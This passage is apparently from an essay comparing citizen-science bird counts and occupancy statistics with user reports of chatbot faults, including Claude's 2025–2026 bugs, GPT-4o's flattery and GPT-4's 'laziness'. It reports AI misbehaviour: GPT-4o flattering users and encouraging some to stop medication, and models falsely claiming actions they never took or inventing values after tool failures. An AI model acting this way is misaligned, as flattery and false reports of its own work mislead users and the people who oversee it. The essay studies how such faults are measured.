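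The team compared eight language models' answers with the reviewers' final answers. Several models matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on three of the five classifications. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' errors and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on every classification.

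That improvement may not carry over to new incidents, because the team used the same 10 incidents to find the errors, revise the instructions and measure the result. The test of the model-scored posts from X has the same weakness, but this sample is even smaller. Even a model that classified all 10 incidents correctly could have an error rate as high as 26 percent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one, with some incidents set aside for testing. Neither the humans nor the models checked whether the reported events had happened.

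WeAudit, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, gives more of the judging to users. They compare the images that a text-to-image program produces from different prompts, report possible harms and discuss them with one another. Someone from a group that an image stereotypes may notice and explain a problem that others missed.

Discussion can also make people's opinions less independent, as when a second iNaturalist user accepts the first identification without looking closely. A chatbot project could ask each person to record a private judgment before reading anyone else's. Suppose 3 of 10 users think at first that a reply is manipulative, and 9 of 10 think so after discussion. Someone may have pointed out a detail the others missed, or the group may have followed its most confident member. If the project keeps both sets of votes and the discussion, a later reviewer can look for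 the argument that changed people's minds.

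## Reports checked against independent measurements

A reviewer can judge whether one report is believable, but researchers need a separate measurement to tell how far thousands of accepted reports are from the truth. Ornithologists can compare eBird lists with planned surveys and expert counts. People who complain about a chatbot usually have to wait for the company to investigate, which it may never do.

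### Species on a list

In Taiwan's Breeding Bird Survey, trained volunteers visit fixed sites twice each breeding season. At a full site, a volunteer stops at ten points within a 2 by 2 km square and counts birds for six minutes at each. Shen, Ding and Tsai (2023), in *Comparing avian species richness estimates from structured and semi-structured citizen science data*, matched 92 of these sites with 564 complete eBird checklists from the same squares, months and morning hours.

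A one-hour eBird list had about 56 percent as many species as an average survey visit, which also involved an hour of counting. In the curve Shen and colleagues fitted, this figure rises slowly with time, to about 68 percent for a two-hour list and 78 percent for a 200-minute list.

Shen and colleagues then estimated how many species each list had missed, using a method called Chao1, which assumes that a list with many species represented by a single bird probably missed others. The estimated number missed is the square of the number of species with one bird, divided by twice the number with two. If a list of 20 species has six with one bird and three with two, the estimate is 6²/(2 × 3), or six missed species. This correction raised the eBird figure from 56 to 69 percent. When they corrected the survey counts as well, it fell to 59 percent. The correction was least reliable for short lists,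 which tend to have many single birds, and it raised some of them above the survey's figure.

The gap partly reflects differences in how the birds were counted, so eBird users didn't necessarily overlook almost half the birds around them. About 95 percent of the lists came from people who stayed in one place, while the survey volunteers visited ten points, often in different habitats. The volunteers also had training and went out only in good weather. And the comparison treated each eBird list separately, although the median site had 14, which together would have included more species than any one list.

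### Ducks in plain view

The wastewater ponds in Philomath, Oregon, are a fairer place to test observers, because the ducks, grebes and gulls there swim in the open. Between 2010 and 2019 a professional ornithologist regularly drove around the ponds and counted every bird. *Benchmark Bird Surveys Help Quantify Counting Accuracy in a Citizen-Science Database* (2021) compares these counts with 1,406 eBird checklists that 246 birders submitted on the same days.

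The birders' counts of 20 species were too low 76 percent of the time. The median count was 29 percent below the benchmark when the researchers left out cases in which a birder missed a species altogether, and 49 percent below when they included them. One count of Northern Shovelers, ducks that feed in dense, moving groups, was 1,443 too low, and another was 1,048 too high.

The ornithologist's counts, which served as the benchmark, also had errors. The researchers compared some of them with photographs taken within two minutes and found the counts 0.4 percent low on average. On 84 days the ornithologist counted twice, and the second count averaged 8 percent lower, though these were mostly days when many birds were migrating. Both errors are small compared with the birders' 29 percent error.

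Birders who listed more of the species present also tended to count more accurately. On lists with at least 90 percent of the species, the average error was 15 percent or less. But a good species list did not guarantee an accurate count, and only six of the 246 birders had an average error below 10 percent.

The researchers averaged the birders' counts and compared the resulting mix of species and numbers with the benchmark. In January the average was closer to the benchmark than any individual birder's counts, and in October it was closer than most. However, averaging can't remove the undercount, because most of the birders undercounted.

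An analyst who knows about the undercount can correct for it, at least at this site. The researchers therefore propose a network of sites where dedicated observers make regular benchmark counts. A few such sites could help analysts interpret many ordinary lists, if birders elsewhere make similar errors.

### Population trends

A steady undercount distorts a trend less than it distorts a total. Horns, Adler and Şekercioğlu (2018), in *Using opportunistic citizen science data to estimate avian population trends*, estimated trends for 574 North American species from eBird and compared them with trends from formal breeding bird surveys. They used the number of species on each list as a stand-in for the birder's skill and effort.

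The trends from the eBird lists differed from those in the surveys by an average of 0.4 percent a year. The lists showed 48 percent of species declining, compared with 54 percent in the surveys. The estimates improved little once a species had more than about 10,000 checklists. In The Wildlife Society's *Does citizen science work as well as federal bird monitoring?*, Horns says the method works best for widespread species. One of his examples is the Common Grackle, which still seemed plentiful while its numbers fell by 2 percent a year. At that rate, a third of the birds would be gone in 20 years, while a steady error of 0.4 percent a year would add up to about 8 percent.

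Other researchers criticized this comparison because it could match year-round eBird records with breeding-season counts and because it included species that don't breed in the survey area. *Robustness of simple avian population trend models for semi-structured citizen science data* (Boersch-Supan, Trask and Baillie, 2019) avoided both problems. For 141 British species from 2005 to 2017, it compared complete lists from BirdTrack, a British project similar to eBird, with a survey of randomly selected sites.

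For 90 of the 141 species, the two sources rose and fell together over the years. They agreed better for common species and for those whose numbers had changed a lot. But the lists were a poor guide to long-term trends. The published figures imply that the lists showed a clear increase or decrease for about 104 species. The survey showed the same trend for about 56 of these, no clear trend for 40 and the opposite trend for 8. Willow Warblers, for example, were increasing according to the lists but declining according to the survey.

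The lists also tended to understate change, with trends about two-thirds as large as the survey's on average. But the Little Egret, Cetti's Warbler, Red Kite and Ring-necked Parakeet increased much faster on the lists than in the survey. All four had recently colonized or returned to Britain and were spreading. Boersch-Supan and colleagues suspect that even complete lists are biased toward newly arrived species. People may go where the new birds are, or be more careful to record them.

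Changes over short periods are even harder to measure. *Comparing the reliability of relative bird abundance indices from standardized surveys* (Feng and Che-Castaldo, 2021) covers 14 species in Massachusetts that can cause power outages. For many of them, eBird and the standardized survey showed similar trends over several years, but their year-to-year changes matched less well. Together with the Danish study, in which casual records missed most declines, these comparisons suggest that amateur lists are good at showing large changes in common birds but much worse at showing small or brief ones, which are the kind chatbot users often argue about.

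### Chatbot claims with a later answer

The survey volunteers and the Oregon ornithologist counted birds on a schedule, regardless of what eBird users reported. Few measurements of chatbots are made this way, so the evidence comes mainly from cases in which users complained enough for a company to investigate. The table lists five of these cases.

| Case | What users noticed | A common explanation | What came out later |
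|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, December 2023 | Short or unfinished answers | The model slows down in winter | No established cause |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Extreme flattery | A new update | The update was responsible |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Worse answers | Anthropic was saving computing power | Three infrastructure bugs |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | The same long text in repeated replies | The model had learned a real company document | Anthropic confirmed it |
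| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Forgetfulness and weaker code | Anthropic had weakened the model | Three changes to the software around the model |

### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which found three bugs in the systems that run the model.

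The earliest problem began on August 5, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent.

An invented example shows why the early reports looked like noise. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary replies are bad enough to complain about, and the wrong server raises this to 20 percent. With 0.8 percent of requests on the wrong server, the overall share of bad replies rises from 5 to 5.12 percent, which is too small a change to detect from complaints. With 16 percent on the wrong server, the share rises to 7.4 percent, and complaints increase by almost half. Even then, most of the bad replies would be unrelated to the bug,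 and the people who posted them would be right that something was wrong but mistaken that it had affected their own replies.

The bug also affected some people more than others, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the period. Some of them had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, so both "it's broken" and "it works fine for me" could be honest reports.

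A different bug had a much more recognizable symptom. From August 25, a faulty configuration occasionally made the model likely to produce text that should have been very improbable. According to Anthropic, a few people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Unlike the bread recipe that turned into Spanish, this had nothing to do with the user's settings. A screenshot of the greeting would have been far more useful to an engineer than many posts saying that Claude had become stupid, because ordinary variation hardly ever produces stray Thai. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

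The remaining bug, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. After confirming the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed user reports about Claude Opus 3 that fitted it, and withdrew the faulty code from that model too. The reports helped to show how far a known bug extended.

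Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users submitted them as feedback.

Many users had suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save computing power. The company denied this and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that denial, or the rest of the account, against the company's records. The admission that the bugs existed is easier to believe than the denial because it was embarrassing to make.

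### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code. On April 14, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed three changes to the product and ruled out a fault in the API.

| Change | In effect | Consequence for users |
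|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude thinks before answering | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| An instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Weaker code |

The system was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The bug also made the system reprocess text that it would normally have kept in temporary storage. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

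Sorting the complaints by theme would probably have separated "Claude forgets things" from "my limit runs out too soon", although they apparently had the same cause. It would also have grouped together many complaints of "Claude is getting worse", although these had three causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms differed greatly depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. An analyst who had the date, the thinking level and the length of any break in the session could have begun to separate the complaints by cause.

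Anthropic's testers had trouble for some of the same reasons. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how the program displays Claude's thinking both hid the reasoning bug from them. The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of testing. One test showed a 3 percent drop only when the company ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

The lower thinking level was different because Anthropic knew from its tests that answers would be slightly less capable and waits much shorter. It announced the change in a message inside the program and later made the setting easier to see, but most users didn't change it. Those who complained were right that the answers had become less capable, though they could have changed the setting responsible.

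Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The executive supported this complaint with an analysis of logs from thousands of sessions. In the later logs, Claude read fewer files before it edited code, and its visible reasoning was shorter. The logs were much better evidence than a screenshot because they also included sessions in which nothing went wrong.

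Anthropic's staff objected that the program had begun to hide some of Claude's reasoning, so a drop in visible reasoning didn't necessarily mean that Claude was reasoning less. That is a good objection to one of the measures, but a change in the display can't affect how many files Claude reads. Claude could still have read fewer files for an innocent reason, such as the team moving from unfamiliar code to routine edits, and the logs came from a single team with no comparison group. The analysis also dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account, so either something else had also changed or some of the early decline came from the team's own work.

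The software developer Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the harness and that the models were not to blame. That distinction matters to an engineer looking for the fault, but for paying Claude Code customers the product had become worse either way. Some had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, according to Fortune, and at least one still had doubts after reading the explanation.

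### Flattery from GPT-4o

Users were most successful with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when they noticed the chatbot's flattery within days and correctly attributed it to the new version. Dai and colleagues describe complaints that the chatbot encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Other users wrote that it had become worse at quantitative tasks.

This case was easier to check than the Claude bugs because the change was sudden, and a user who doubted a screenshot could ask a similar question and see the same behavior. OpenAI could also test the explanation by restoring the earlier version.

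OpenAI later wrote that the update had made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened other training that kept flattery in check. Before the release, a few users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. The ratings helped cause the fault because a thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, and people often like flattery. Users' complaints helped expose it by describing what the chatbot had done, which gave OpenAI something to examine.

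### GPT-4 in December 2023

An older case shows that a real complaint can lead to a weak explanation. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. They got outlines instead of finished code, with instructions to fill in the rest themselves. OpenAI acknowledged the feedback in December, said it had not updated the model since November 11, and promised to look into the problem.

Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. This was possible because ChatGPT's hidden instructions include the date. A developer named Rob Lynch tested the idea through the API. He repeatedly gave the model the same programming task, telling it that it was May in half of the requests and December in the other half. The 477 replies for May averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 for December averaged 4,086. Chance alone would produce a difference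 this large less than once in a million times.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher in human-computer interaction, repeated Lynch's test and found no significant difference. A failed repetition is strong evidence against the original result only if the sample is large enough. Based on Lynch's figures, a repetition with 80 replies for each month would miss a real difference of the size he reported more than 40% of the time, while one with 200 would miss it less than 10% of the time. Lynch's result also came from a single prompt, and nobody established that the date had the same effect on other tasks.

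Even if the difference was real, it could hardly explain the complaints. The December replies were only 5 percent shorter, and a slightly shorter program may be just as complete. Lynch could have tested the complaints more directly by counting how often the model left code unfinished. In January 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 intended to reduce this "laziness". This suggests that the company took the behavior seriously, but it never published a full explanation.

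### A document about Claude's character

In late November 2025, Richard Weiss, a Claude user, published a long text about the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. He had obtained it from Claude Opus 4.5. Chatbots readily invent secret instructions when asked about them, so other users had good reason to doubt that the text was genuine.

Weiss's main evidence was that the text stayed consistent across attempts. When a chatbot invents a long document, the details usually change from one attempt to the next, so long passages that come back almost word for word suggest that the model memorized them. This evidence is stronger if the model's settings allow some randomness. A model that always picks the most probable next word will tend to repeat even an invention exactly, just as the Greenwich schoolboys who looked at the same dots drew the same false canals.

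Consistency also can't show whether a memorized text came from an official document, a draft or something a stranger posted online. In early December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document the company had used in training, so Weiss was right about the main question. She added that the versions users had obtained were mostly faithful but not always accurate.

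### Symptoms and causes

In both Claude cases, users noticed a real change, but many were wrong about its cause. They could see the replies but not the servers, the stored reasoning or the hidden instructions. An explanation such as "the company is saving money" fits almost any decline in quality, so no symptom was evidence against it. With GPT-4o, the cause was easier to identify because the change was sudden, affected nearly everyone and followed an update.

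A project that collects reports should ask people what happened and when, and store their theories separately. Birders already work this way. Their checklists can help show that Wood Thrushes are declining even if none of the birders knows why.

Dai and colleagues describe a similar division of labor in VAERS, the US system for reports of health problems after vaccination. An unusually high number of reports of a problem after a particular vaccine leads to further research, but the reports alone don't settle whether the vaccine caused the problem. VAERS reports drew attention in this way to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination.

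The five cases are well known partly because the complaints were explained, so they can't show how often complaints about chatbots are right. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually publish this much technical detail about its infrastructure, and companies don't write postmortems about weeks when users were merely unlucky or in a bad mood. Suppose users of various chatbots start 100 waves of complaint in a year, and 20 of them have a real fault behind them. If the companies publish explanations for five of those 20 and say nothing about the other 95 waves, a reader will know of only five waves and conclude that users are always right, when the true figure is one in five.

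### Fixed prompts every day

Volunteers could fill part of this gap by running the same prompts every day, whether or not anyone was complaining. This would be the nearest equivalent to the Oregon ornithologist's counts. Some independent websites already run a few dozen programming tasks through Claude Code each day and publish the share it completes.

A few dozen tasks are enough to reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one. If a chatbot normally completes 60 percent of 50 tasks, its daily score will typically be about 7 points too high or too low by chance, and about one day in twenty it will be off by 14 points or more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point drop, a tracker would need about 4,200 runs before the change and as many after it. At 50 runs a day, that would take 84 days on each side, while Anthropic's instruction to be brief lasted only four days.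 Using identical tasks each day reduces the number of runs needed somewhat, because some of the variation comes from differences between tasks. A large group would help more, since 840 volunteers running five tasks each could complete 4,200 runs in a day.

Faults are much easier to detect if they almost never occur when a chatbot is working normally. Suppose a bug puts stray Thai or Chinese characters in 1 of every 1,000 English replies. Volunteers who collected 2,000 English replies a day would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one affected reply on the first day, and even one or two would justify a closer look.

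Volunteers should collect replies from many accounts and separate conversations. During the routing bug, a misdirected conversation kept going to the same server, so 50 messages from one conversation would have added little information beyond the first message. Volunteers should also run the prompts at random times, because the worst of the bug lasted only hours.

Volunteers would also have to use the same product as everyone else. A tracker that used the API would have detected nothing wrong in March 2026, because the faults were in Claude Code. Even a tracker that used Claude Code would have missed the reasoning bug if it started a new session for every task. To find it, volunteers would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then resume it.

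The tracker itself also needs checking, which volunteers could do by running the same prompts on an open-weight model stored on their own computers, with the same settings every time. If that model's score fell on the same day as the chatbot's, the most likely cause would be a change in the scoring or the testing software. Volunteers should also keep some prompts private so that a company couldn't improve its score by preparing for them.

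Fixed prompts will miss anything they weren't designed to find. Programming tasks would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, which ordinary users noticed without looking for it. But once users have described a new fault, volunteers can add a prompt for it and measure how often it occurs from then on. If complaints tripled in a week when the tracker showed no change, the volunteers could publish that. This would put on record the kind of complaint that companies rarely write about, though it wouldn't prove the users wrong, since the tracker might lack the right prompt.

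## A pooled estimate for one chatbot behavior, worked through

Daily runs of fixed prompts can show that a fault has become more common on those prompts. To find out how often it occurs in ordinary use, a project has to pool records of ordinary sessions and correct them for the volunteers' mistakes. The project and numbers below are invented, but the corrections are standard.

In this invented project, 400 volunteers each log 25 sessions with a chatbot, 10,000 in all. For every session, they fill in a short checklist and mark whether the chatbot claimed to have done something it had not, such as sending an email. The company is introducing a new version gradually, so 240 volunteers have version A throughout and 160 have version B.

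*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior a false action claim, such as "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when no reminder exists. It distinguishes this from an empty commitment, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't run again until the user writes. The volunteers' form would need the same distinction, or some volunteers would report empty commitments as false action claims.

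### Sessions, turns or requests

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Turns per session | 10 | 20 |
| Total turns | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Sessions with a report | 60 | 80 |
| Reports per session | 1% | 2% |
| Reports per turn | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Version B's rate of false claims appears twice as high per session but no higher per turn. A user can use the per-session rate to estimate how likely a conversation is to include a false claim, if her conversations are about as long as the volunteers'. An engineer checking whether each reply from B is riskier needs the per-turn rate.

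Dividing by turns is fair if B's users gave it bigger tasks. But if B itself makes conversations longer, as failures may have done in the MonitrLLM pilot, its users get twice as many false claims for the same work. The project could find out which is true by giving both groups the same tasks and counting reports per task.

A chatbot is also unlikely to claim that it set a reminder unless someone wanted one. Suppose A's users asked for an action 1,200 times and B's users asked 2,000 times. The rates per request would then be 5 percent for A and 4 percent for B, so B would look slightly better.

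Tang and colleagues used only requests of this kind, 293 in all. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about what they could do, 45.9 percent of their responses failed. A more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 percent, but it also judged its own replies. These figures include empty promises as well as false claims. They can't be compared with a rate per session, because every test prompt gave the model an opportunity to fail. Tang and colleagues also searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for suitable requests, but no candidate passed their review. A model that handled such requests badly could therefore have a rate per session close to zero in those collections.

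### False reports and missed cases

Some of the 140 reports will be wrong, and some of the other 9,860 sessions will contain a false claim that the volunteer missed. Reviewers therefore check 50 randomly chosen reports and confirm 30. They also read 500 randomly chosen sessions without a report and find 5 missed cases.

- True reports: 140 × 30/50 = 84
- Missed cases: 9,860 × 5/500 ≈ 99
- Estimated rate: (84 + 99)/10,000 ≈ 1.8 percent

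On these figures, the volunteers caught 84 of about 183 cases, or 46 percent. The uncorrected rate of 1.4 percent is fairly close to 1.8 percent only because 56 false reports offset more than half of the missed cases.

The estimate of 99 missed cases depends on just five discoveries. A 95 percent confidence interval for 5 out of 500 runs from about 0.33 to 2.3 percent, and the result varies widely across that range.

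| | Missed cases in all | Estimated rate | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 32 | 1.2% | 72% |
| Best estimate | 99 | 1.8% | 46% |
| High end | 228 | 3.1% | 27% |

The check of 50 reports also adds some uncertainty, but about 95 percent of the variance comes from the estimate of missed cases. Reviewers with more time should therefore read more sessions without reports before they check the other 90 reports. Reading 2,000 such sessions and finding 20 missed cases would narrow the range to between 1.4 and 2.4 percent.

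A language model can help reviewers choose what to read. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched WildChat for programmers who expected abilities the chatbot didn't have, such as opening a web page. A model instructed to be permissive screened 11,429 conversations and flagged 754. People then checked all 754 and found such expectations in 450.

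Suppose a model flags 250 of the 9,860 sessions in the same way. Reviewers read all 250 and confirm 80 missed cases, then read a random 500 of the remaining 9,610 and find none. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent in the remaining sessions, or 57 more cases. This puts the total number of missed cases between 80 and 137, and the estimated rate between about 1.6 and 2.2 percent. The reviewers have read 750 sessions instead of 2,000 and have a narrower range.

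The correction may not work equally well for both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when a language model grades several systems, an evaluator who measures the grader's errors on all of them together has to justify applying the result to each one. Volunteers pose the same problem. About 300 of the original 500 sessions would come from version A and 200 from version B. If two of the five missed cases were from A and three from B, the corrected rates would be about 1.3 percent for A and 2.7 percent for B. If four were from A and one from B, the rates would be about 1.9 and 1.7 percent, so a difference of two sessions would reverse the apparent ranking.

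The reviewers also can't reuse their 60 percent confirmation rate next month. If the fault became half as common and the volunteers were just as careful, they would make about as many false reports but only half as many true ones, so the share of true reports would fall to about 43 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses the grader's error rates, as the earlier correction for individual contributors did. These rates are more likely to carry over, though a project would still have to check them when the chatbot or its users changed.

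### Several sessions from the same person

The 10,000 sessions contain less information than 10,000 sessions from different people would, because sessions from the same volunteer tend to be alike. One volunteer may ask the chatbot to send emails every day, while another only discusses novels. Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-person correlation, which is 0 if two sessions from one person are no more alike than sessions from two different people.

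A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but for a rare event it is considerable. If a volunteer has reported the fault in one session, the chance that she reports it in any other given session rises from 1.4 to about 11 percent. With *m* sessions per person and a correlation of *r*, the design effect is:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r* = 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4

Dividing 10,000 by 3.4 gives about 2,900 effective sessions. The 95 percent margin of error on the uncorrected rate widens from 0.23 to 0.42 percentage points.

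Clustering also weakens the evidence that B has more reports per session than A. If all the sessions were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 0.01 percent of the time. With the design effect, that rises to about 3 percent. The comparison would be stronger if every volunteer had used both versions, because each person's habits would affect both rates.

Recruiting more people helps much more than asking the same people for more sessions. If the 400 volunteers logged 50 sessions each, the project would have 20,000 sessions but only about 3,400 effective ones. If 1,000 volunteers logged 10 each, it would have the original 10,000 sessions and about 5,300 effective ones.

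An analyst can also handle clustering without calculating a design effect. Tang and colleagues collected 23,440 responses from the four open-weight models by using each request many times. To get their confidence intervals, they repeatedly drew random sets of requests, keeping all the responses to each request together. The volunteer project could draw random sets of volunteers in the same way. This wouldn't account for links between volunteers, such as a prompt that several of them copied from one post.

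### Toads that nobody heard

Reviewers could find missed cases because the sessions were saved. Ecologists usually can't recheck a past visit for overlooked birds, so they use repeated visits and an occupancy model, as in the Wood Thrush comparison.

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, introduced a widely used version. Let *ψ* be the share of ponds that have toads, and *d* the chance of hearing toads on one visit to a pond that has them. If an observer hears them only on the second and fourth of five visits, the probability of that record is:

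*ψ*(1 − *d*)*d*(1 − *d*)*d*(1 − *d*)

A pond where nobody hears toads may have silent toads or none, so its probability has two parts:

*ψ*(1 − *d*)^5 + (1 − *ψ*)

The analyst multiplies the probabilities for all the ponds and finds the values of *ψ* and *d* that make the product largest. If half the ponds have toads and *d* is 0.3, observers will miss the toads on all five visits at 17 percent of the occupied ponds. About one in seven ponds without a detection will therefore have toads.

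MacKenzie and colleagues tried this on records from Frogwatch USA, whose volunteers listened for three minutes after sundown at wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34 percent, but the model estimated that toads were at 49 percent of the sites. Volunteers heard spring peepers at 83 percent of sites, and the model raised that only to 85 percent. The toad estimate had a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been 34 or 64 percent.

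The model assumes that a site's state doesn't change during the survey, that detections at different sites are independent, and that nobody records a species that isn't there. It can allow *d* to vary with conditions such as temperature if observers record them. It also needs enough visits. In simulations with two visits per site, the estimates were reasonable only when *d* was at least 0.5.

### When some detections are false

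False positives become a bigger problem as visits accumulate. If *f* is the chance of a false detection on one visit to an empty site, the chance of at least one in *T* visits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. In *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, Royle and Link (2006) added *f* to the model and applied it to a bird survey with 50 stops, each visited 11 times.

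Even a low error rate can add up over repeated visits, as it did for the Song Sparrow. The model that assumed there were no false positives estimated that the species was present at 52 percent of stops. The new model estimated 41 percent, with *f* at only 1.9 percent. Over 11 visits, that error rate would produce at least one false report of a Song Sparrow at 19 percent of the stops where the species was absent, enough to account for the whole difference. The estimate for the Common Yellowthroat fell by half, from 72 to 36 percent.

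However, the data can't show which group of stops is occupied. The model fits equally well if 80 percent of stops are occupied, *d* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.4, or if 20 percent are occupied, *d* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.7. Royle and Link chose between such answers by assuming that *d* is larger than *f*. Even then, the few detections at a stop could be false or could come from a real bird that is hard to hear, so the yellowthroat may not be as scarce as the new estimate suggests.

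Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, reduced this problem by treating some detections as certain. If *b* is the share of true detections that are certain, each visit has these probabilities:

| | Nothing recorded | Uncertain detection | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species absent | 1 − *f* | *f* | 0 |
| Species present | 1 − *d* | (1 − *b*)*d* | *bd* |

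A certain detection establishes that the species is present, and the pattern of detections at such sites helps in interpreting the uncertain detections. Miller and colleagues tested this by playing recorded frog calls at sites where they knew the right answer. The standard model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80 percent, while the new models were highly accurate when a small portion of the true detections counted as certain.

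Their field data were less decisive. They studied three frog species, treating a loud chorus or a captured frog as a certain detection and a few isolated calls as an uncertain one. For the pickerel frog, allowing for false positives cut the estimated occupancy by more than half, but the models with and without false positives fit the data almost equally well. For the bullfrog, the model without false positives fit slightly better.

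In the invented chatbot project, volunteers made 56 false reports in about 9,800 clean sessions, or 0.57 percent. At that rate, a version that never made a false action claim would still have a 44 percent chance of at least one report in 100 sessions, and at least one report would be almost certain in 1,000. Asking whether anyone has ever reported the fault is therefore useless for a popular chatbot, so the project has to compare rates.

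### A state that doesn't stay fixed

A pond that has toads in April will probably still have them in May, but a company can change a chatbot between two sessions without telling anyone. Suppose volunteers test 200 setups, each a different combination of phone, language and settings. The fault affects 100 of them and appears in 60 percent of tests on those setups. Volunteers test each setup once a day for four days, but the company silently fixes the fault after the second day.

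The volunteers will detect the fault in about 84 setups. A model that assumes a fixed state and a constant *d* will treat the two clean days as days when the volunteers missed a fault that was still there. Its estimate of *d* will therefore be low, and it will estimate that about 128 setups are affected. An analyst could give each day its own value of *d*, which would work if the fix reached everyone at once. But with a gradual release, some setups would change on Tuesday and others on Wednesday, and nobody outside the company would know which.

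*Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the method to sites that gain or lose a species over time. Ecologists usually group visits into seasons and assume that a site's occupancy changes only between seasons. A chatbot project could treat each version as a season, but it would need the dates of the updates.

The state can change even when the model doesn't. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61 percent of runs with one harness and 93.5 percent with another. In the first harness, some models output an action and a final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and stopped before running the action, so the run ended with a confident answer that no tool result supported.

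Outside services can also affect a chatbot's behavior. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool returned nothing usable, whether the models invented a value depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signaled the failure. If a calendar service changed its error messages, a chatbot might therefore mislead people more or less often, even though the version number on the volunteers' screens stayed the same.

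### Volunteers and other users

Frogwatch volunteers chose which wetlands to visit, so the 49 percent applies to the sites they chose and may not hold for the rest of Maryland. The 1.8 percent has the same limitation because it comes from sessions by people willing to fill in 25 checklists.

Suppose 70 percent of the volunteers' sessions were about programming, with a fault rate of 1 percent, and the rest had a fault rate of 3.7 percent. The overall rate would be about 1.8 percent. If only 20 percent of all users' sessions are about programming, reweighting the two rates gives an adjusted rate of 3.2 percent. The project can make this adjustment only for differences it recorded, and only if someone publishes how the whole population uses the chatbot. It can't adjust for the possibility that volunteers word their requests more carefully than other people do.

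### Reading and running sessions again

A saved transcript suits the occupancy model better than a pond does, because the transcript doesn't change between readings. Each reader can count as one visit.

Suppose a second reviewer reads the same 500 sessions and finds 4 unreported cases, 3 of which the first reviewer had also found. Since the first reviewer caught three-quarters of the second's cases, we divide the first reviewer's 5 cases by three-quarters to get about 6.7 in the sample, or 131 in all the sessions without a report. The estimated rate rises from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. If some cases are so subtle that both reviewers tend to miss them, even 2.2 percent is too low.

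In an early trial by O'Brien and colleagues, people labeled 29 conversations for 11 kinds of misconception. Their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because a reader could overlook a single phrase in a long transcript. The researchers later narrowed the list to eight kinds with clear examples. They could apply new definitions to conversations from 2023 and 2024 because the text still existed, whereas an ornithologist can't ask a new question about a bird that nobody recorded.

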